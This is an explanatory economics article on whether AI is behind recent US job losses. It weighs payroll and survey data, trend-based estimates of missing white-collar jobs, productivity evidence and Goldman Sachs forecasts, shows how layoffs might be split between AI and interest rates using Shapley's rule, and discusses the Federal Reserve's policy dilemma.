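The losses were mostly in office support and customer service, and mostly among young people without a degree, which is not where public debate has focused. Software and other technical occupations contributed little. This makes poor preparation at college an unlikely explanation and weakens the case for the technology hiring boom. Remote work remains a possible explanation, because adjusting for how common it was in each occupation removed up to about half of the decline.

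Like the Stanford gap, the estimate is relative, and much of the contrast is with health care and service jobs, where the number of young workers held up.

Other national data agree that totals are flat but differ about young workers. The Stanford payroll records show no economy-wide loss. SIEPR calculates that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 in the least exposed. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that people in highly exposed work have become less likely to find or switch jobs, and that the drop is larger than for other workers, which fits a decline in hiring.

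Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their payroll gap against the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a much larger household survey. In the survey, the gap in young people's employment between the most and least exposed occupations was only about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely in professional services, information and finance, where both showed a gap of more than 20 points. But in education, health and public administration, the survey showed young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, while the payroll records showed a small gap in the opposite direction.

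A change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers may explain part of this. Young people may also have found office jobs at employers outside the payroll sample. Either way, the 19% gap represents the whole country poorly, though it may represent banks, consultancies and technology firms fairly well.

### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which analyses labour market data, and the organisation RAISE US published a much larger estimate. They put the number of white-collar jobs in the United States 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and names AI as a possible cause.

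The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the other 800,000 jobs depend on the trend line, which is a guess about how many jobs there would have been. If white-collar employment was exactly on trend in April 2023, the line implies growth of 800,000 since then. But April 2023 came soon after a hiring boom. If employment was then 500,000 above trend, the line implies growth of 1.3 million, and 500,000 of the 700,000 lost jobs only brought employment back to the trend's April 2023 level.

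Small differences in the slope of the trend line matter a great deal. If there were 40 million white-collar jobs at the start of 2020 (a round number for illustration), growth of 1.5% a year would bring the total to 44.2 million by late 2026, and growth of 1% would bring it to 42.8 million. The difference is 1.4 million jobs, nearly the whole gap. A trend line that starts just after the 2008 recession would be too steep, because it would treat the recovery as normal growth.

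The trend also assumes that the 2010s continued, with mostly very low interest rates and a growing labour force. The labour force has since shrunk by a million in a year, so employers could not have filled every job the trend projects. But the smaller labour force doesn't fully explain the gap, because the rest of the economy found 4.4 million more workers while white-collar jobs fell short of the trend. The estimate measures that shortfall but can't show whether AI, overhiring or interest rates caused it.

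### Would mass replacement show up in productivity?

Oxford Economics argued that if AI had replaced workers on a large scale, output per worker would have risen in 2025. The same test can be applied to newer figures. It also covers hires that were never made, which layoff counts leave out, because replacing workers with AI raises output per hour whether an employer dismisses someone or leaves a vacancy empty. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, but above the average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

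If AI had taken over the work of 5% of these businesses' staff (nearly 7 million people) in the past year, that alone would have raised output per hour by about 5%. Even if all of them had found new jobs where they produced only half as much as the average worker, output per hour would have risen by 2.5%. Actual growth from all causes was lower than that, so AI is not replacing workers on that scale.

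If AI replaced workers in only a few occupations, the effect would be nearly invisible in national figures. Even 300,000 customer service staff would be only about 0.2% of the roughly 135 million people who work for private employers, and productivity growth usually varies by more than that from year to year. Far fewer cuts were blamed on AI in 2025, so they would be nearly invisible too.

The 1.5 million missing jobs, spread over the three and a half years since April 2023, come to about 430,000 a year, or 0.3% of private jobs. If white-collar workers produce twice as much as the average worker, replacing all 1.5 million jobs with AI would have added about 0.6 points a year to productivity growth. That equals the difference between 2.1% and the earlier average of 1.5%, but the match doesn't show that AI was the cause, because several other things could have raised productivity by that much.

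AI can raise output per hour without replacing anyone. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that productivity has grown faster in industries with more AI adoption, but they found no clear evidence that adoption was associated with changes in employment. They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues came closer to a causal estimate in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*. They studied more than 12,000 firms and predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms, which makes the estimate depend much less on the firm's own choice to adopt. They estimated that adoption raised output per worker by 4% and found no loss of jobs.

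Like the Oxford Economics note, the productivity figures provide little evidence about job cuts that firms make in anticipation of AI or to pay for data centres, because software has not yet taken over any work in either case.

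## Can AI and a weak economy both cause the same job loss?

AI and a weak economy can cause job losses together. Early in 2026, according to Axios, the Federal Reserve's Cleveland branch reported "increased caution in hiring", with firms "strategically using technology to limit hiring". Those firms might have hired more people if business had been better, or if they had not had the technology. Studies of AI and jobs usually treat the causes as alternatives, so they don't attribute to AI any losses that interest rates or overhiring explain.

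### Why firms automate when business is bad

Replacing people with software disrupts a firm's work for a while, and the disruption costs less when business is slow. Suppose a mail-order company would lose three weeks of business while it moved its order desk to software that will save it $200,000. In a good year the company earns $100,000 a week, so switching costs $300,000 and isn't worth it. In a slump it earns $20,000 a week, so switching costs $60,000 and pays for itself.

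Firms can also defend dismissals more easily in a slump. A profitable firm that replaces its clerks looks greedy and may lose the goodwill of the staff it keeps, while a firm with falling sales can say it had no choice. Managers who tolerate an oversized department in good years also face pressure to shrink it once profits fall.

Recessions also discourage automation, because firms have less cash and lenders are more cautious. Firms automate when workers are scarce, too. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) attributes the faster productivity growth of recent years to the shortage of workers after the pandemic, which led firms to invest in labour-saving technology. But a firm that automates because it can't find staff puts few people out of work.

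### Routine jobs in past recessions

The longest-running evidence is about routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator, whose tasks follow explicit rules. Siu and Jaimovich, in *Jobless Recoveries*, found that employment used to turn around about four months after a recession, on average, but took 21 months after more recent ones. They attribute the delay to the loss of routine jobs. In their data, nearly all of that loss happened in downturns, and in recent decades the jobs did not come back when the economy recovered.

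This pattern does not prove that automation speeds up in recessions. Suppose technology removes 2% of an occupation's jobs every year, while the economy adds 2% in good years and removes 5% in a recession. The number of jobs stays flat in good years and falls by 7% in the recession. All the automation seems to have happened in the recession, although technology removed jobs at the same pace throughout. Routine workers are also common in factories, which lose jobs in any recession and were losing them to imports as well.

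The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 developed countries and found no sign that technology slowed the recovery of jobs outside the United States. If technology alone caused jobless recoveries, other rich countries that adopted it should have had them too.

*Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2018) compares US metropolitan areas that the 2008 recession hit much harder with areas it hit less hard. Employers in both could buy the same technology, so if recessions speed up automation, employers in the hard-hit areas should have changed their work more. Job advertisements there did come to demand more skills than advertisements elsewhere, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. Areas and firms that raised their requirements more also tended to increase their capital investment more. The effect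 was strongest in routine office work.

Employers may simply have become choosier because they had more applicants. An employer with 200 applicants for a clerk's job can require a degree and still fill the job, and other researchers have found that employers raise their requirements when workers are plentiful. This explanation fits 2010 better than 2015, when national unemployment had fallen to 5%. It also doesn't explain why pay in routine office jobs rose relative to pay in other occupations, since an employer with plenty of applicants doesn't need to pay more.

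The study is good evidence that the recession changed how firms worked, but it does not measure how many workers technology replaced. The working-paper version, Hershbein and Kahn (2016), attributes part of the change to newer firms replacing older ones, so some of the old jobs may have disappeared because the employer shrank or closed.

### Goldman Sachs's delayed layoffs

Goldman Sachs expects AI to follow the same pattern. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, estimated in an October note that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). He assumed that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%.

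Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady while the economy grew, then fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment. By that estimate, if unemployment rose from 4% to 7%, an occupation with 100,000 workers would lose about 12,000 more jobs over five years than if it had stayed at 4%.

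The 4% may overstate the role of technology, because some of these occupations probably depend more on the business cycle than others. The effect seems smaller in a comparison between industries. A productivity gain from new technology raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more when unemployment was already rising than at other times.

The 9% is a total for the whole transition, not a forecast of the unemployment rate. In June, Briggs put it at about 15 million workers over a decade, or 125,000 a month, roughly ten times the 2026 monthly average of AI cuts in Challenger's count. Most of those workers would find other work. Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market* had an earlier base case in which AI displaced 6% to 7% of workers over ten years but raised unemployment by only 0.6 percentage points. These numbers are consistent if about 0.65% of workers lose their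 jobs to AI each year and each takes roughly a year to find another.

The rise in unemployment therefore depends heavily on how quickly the jobs are lost. If a third of the 9% lost their jobs in a single recession year, the same arithmetic would add 3 points to unemployment, not counting people who lost their jobs because of the recession itself. The total is also uncertain. Goldman's estimate in August 2025 was 6% to 7%, within a range of 3% to 14%, and it later rose to 9% although the productivity assumption did not change.

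Goldman does not expect the recession soon. Its outlook for 2027, which Lichtenberg reported in November, forecasts 2.4% economic growth and another year of little hiring and few layoffs. The bank expects AI to displace more people only after that.

This makes the forecast hard to test for now. As long as the economy grows, Goldman and people who think AI will never replace many workers both predict few AI layoffs. The sceptics include the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". Narayanan compares work to a sandwich whose meat is shrinking while the bun grows, because AI does more of the core task and people spend more time checking and supervising it. The political writer Richard Hanania points out that the world economy grew more slowly from 2023 to 2025 (2.9% a year) than in the 2010s (3.2%). He also lists eight reasons why a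 manager might keep staff whose reports AI could write, such as having someone to share the blame and not wanting to feel like a bad guy.

World growth is a weak test, since few firms had built AI deeply into their work by 2025. Hanania's list is more persuasive, but it supports Goldman's view almost as much as it contradicts it, because firms can best afford to keep people for their company or out of kindness in good years. Narayanan's argument does not depend on the business cycle. If checking the software's work takes as many people as doing the work did, a firm saves nothing by using it, even in a recession.

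The next recession should help separate these views, but job losses in AI-exposed occupations would not be enough to prove Goldman right. Meng and Chen found that young workers in the industries now exposed to AI also fell behind in 2001 and 2008, so the losses would have to be larger than in those recessions or last longer after the economy recovered.

### Sixty lost jobs and two causes

Suppose a bank employs 300 people to process loan applications. High interest rates mean fewer applications, and AI lets the bank process each one with fewer people. The table shows how many jobs the bank would cut in each situation.

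| | Normal interest rates | High interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 20 |
| With AI | 10 | 60 |

With high rates alone, the bank cuts 20 people and keeps the rest for when lending recovers. With AI alone, applications keep growing, so most of the people whose time the software frees can process other applications, and the bank cuts only 10. With both, there is no growth to keep those people busy, and the bank cuts 60.

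Now suppose that both happen and the bank cuts 60 jobs. Without AI it would have cut 20, so AI accounts for 40 of the losses. With normal rates it would have cut 10, so high rates account for 50. High rates alone would have led to 20 cuts and AI alone to 10, but the other 30 needed both causes. Both calculations include those 30, so the totals add up to 90 instead of 60.

For the shares to add up to 60, those 30 losses have to be divided between AI and high rates. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members, and it works for causes too. The rule adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the losses each one adds. If AI comes first, it adds 10 losses and high rates then add 50. If high rates come first, they add 20 and AI then adds 40. The average is 25 for AI and 35 for high rates. With two causes, the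 rule always splits the shared part equally. This is a convention, and nothing about the bank shows that AI should be assigned exactly half.

| Rule | AI | High rates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each cause does alone | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| What removing each cause would save | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Order of arrival, with high rates first | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 25 | 35 | 60 |

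AI's share of the 60 losses ranges from 17% to 67%, depending on the rule used to calculate it, and the best rule depends on the purpose. A central bank that wants to know how many jobs are lost because of high rates, given that AI exists, needs the figure of 50. A government that wants AI companies and lenders to share the cost of helping the 60 people needs a rule whose shares add up to 100%.

The bank can truthfully say that it cut jobs because of AI, since 40 of the 60 jobs would otherwise have survived. It can also truthfully blame interest rates, but it can't accurately say that either cause alone caused all 60 cuts. Whether the charge of AI washing holds depends on the rule used to divide the cuts between the two causes, because AI accounts for most of them under one rule (40) but not under another (25).

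Causes can also overlap. If AI or high rates alone would have eliminated 50 jobs, and the two together 60, removing either one would save only 10. The bank could then use correct arithmetic to claim that neither was to blame for most of the cuts.

Job losses that need both causes also complicate the dispute over interest rates and young workers. An equation that adds the effect of AI to the effect of interest rates has no term for these losses. A researcher who estimated it while rates were high would find that AI eliminated 40 jobs at this bank, and using that figure to predict AI's effect at normal rates would give 40 losses instead of 10. Nobody has measured how many job losses in the real economy need both causes, though Briggs's results suggest that some do.

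By late 2026 the two causes overlapped. Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026) reports that many Federal Reserve officials blame data centre construction for faster price rises. After inflation accelerated in October, many of them signalled support for raising interest rates further. If a housebuilder then lays off a clerk because mortgages have become more expensive, AI is part of the cause, even though software can do no more of the clerk's work than before. Data centre construction cannot explain the rate increases of 2022, which began before the AI boom.

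### Lower interest rates or retraining

The cause of job losses matters for policy because the usual remedies work in different conditions. Lower interest rates encourage firms and households to borrow and spend, so employers who had cut staff for lack of customers hire again. If software has permanently replaced the workers, the extra spending mostly increases demand for workers in other occupations, who may already be scarce, in which case prices rise. Retraining can help displaced people move into those occupations, but it helps little when there are too few vacancies everywhere.

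| | If demand is weak | If the jobs have gone for good |
|---|---|---|
| Lower interest rates | Employers hire again | Prices rise and few of the jobs return |
| Retraining | Better-trained people compete for too few vacancies | People move into occupations that need them |

Economists had the same argument about automation in the 1960s, when the stimulus under debate was a tax cut rather than lower interest rates. Federal Reserve officials have now taken up the argument over AI. In February 2026, Barr said that monetary policy can address a downturn in the business cycle but not structural changes in the economy. He added that the two could be difficult to tell apart in real time, and that some parts of the job market might be changing structurally while others were not.

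A week later, in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026) described how the usual signals could mislead the Fed. AI might put people out of work while economic growth stayed strong. Higher unemployment would then not mean that the economy had slack, or spare capacity that more spending could put to use. Lower interest rates might not reduce that unemployment without adding to inflation, and Cook thought education and workforce policy might suit the problem better.

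Neither governor became less worried during the year. *Fed’s Warsh to take stock of AI revolution* (Saphir and Schneider, 2026) reports that Cook repeated a concern in September that AI would push up unemployment, at least for a while, and that Barr warned in November of "serious short-term disruptions".

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in May 2026, first argued that AI would raise productivity and hold down prices, which might allow lower interest rates. Barr said in February that the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for lower rates, partly because firms' demand for capital pushes rates up. By October, Warsh was calling AI a "shock" whose path might be "very bumpy", according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026).

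In November, Warsh described three scenarios that Fed staff were studying and called them illustrations, not forecasts (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). In one, workers and owners share the gains and the country stays close to full employment. In another, automation raises unemployment while growth remains above its long-term average (Inquisitr, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*). In the third, the returns on AI disappoint and the economy slows.

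AI could raise unemployment in either of the last two scenarios, but they call for opposite responses. Lower interest rates would risk inflation if automation were replacing people in a growing economy, but would be the standard remedy if a collapse in data centre investment weakened demand. Companies could honestly attribute layoffs to AI in both cases, so knowing that AI caused them would not be enough to choose a policy, and economic growth would be a better guide.

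### What each mistake would cost

If the Fed mistook automation for weak demand and cut interest rates, prices would rise faster and most of the lost jobs would not come back. The Fed might then have to raise rates sharply to bring inflation down, which would put other people out of work. Displaced workers might also put off retraining, expecting their old jobs to return.

The opposite mistake would be to blame AI for job losses caused by weak demand and keep interest rates high. Workers whom employers could have hired back would stay unemployed. Kocherlakota's worry about mismatched skills after 2008, which he later conceded was largely misplaced, could have led to a similar mistake. Some of the harm would last, and Barr cites research showing that people who start work in a weak job market can earn less for years. If firms automate most in downturns, an unnecessary slump would also speed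 up the replacement of workers. Officials would then see more job losses from AI and might conclude that they had been right to blame it.

When unemployment is 4% and inflation is 3.7%, as in November 2026, cutting interest rates to save jobs from AI looks riskier than blaming AI and doing nothing. In a recession with low inflation, blaming AI and doing nothing would be the riskier mistake.

Lower interest rates are probably also better at preventing shared losses than at reversing them. In the bank example, 50 of the 60 jobs would have survived if rates had never risen. Cutting rates afterwards would not necessarily bring 50 people back, because the bank would already have reorganised its work around the software. Routine jobs failed to return after past recessions in the same way. This is a reason to act early in a downturn, though officials know least about its cause then.

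Retraining has the opposite problem, because it takes time to work, and Barr calls the record of efforts to help displaced workers "not encouraging". If job losses are concentrated in recessions, many people need help at once. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* quotes Hershbein and Kahn's conclusion that gradual change would still require retraining, but on a much smaller scale at any one time. Barr wants society to start preparing now, while firms are still early in adopting AI, although nobody can be sure yet which workers will need retraining. Unemployment benefits are easier to get right, because they help both people whose old jobs will come back and people who have to find a different kind of work.
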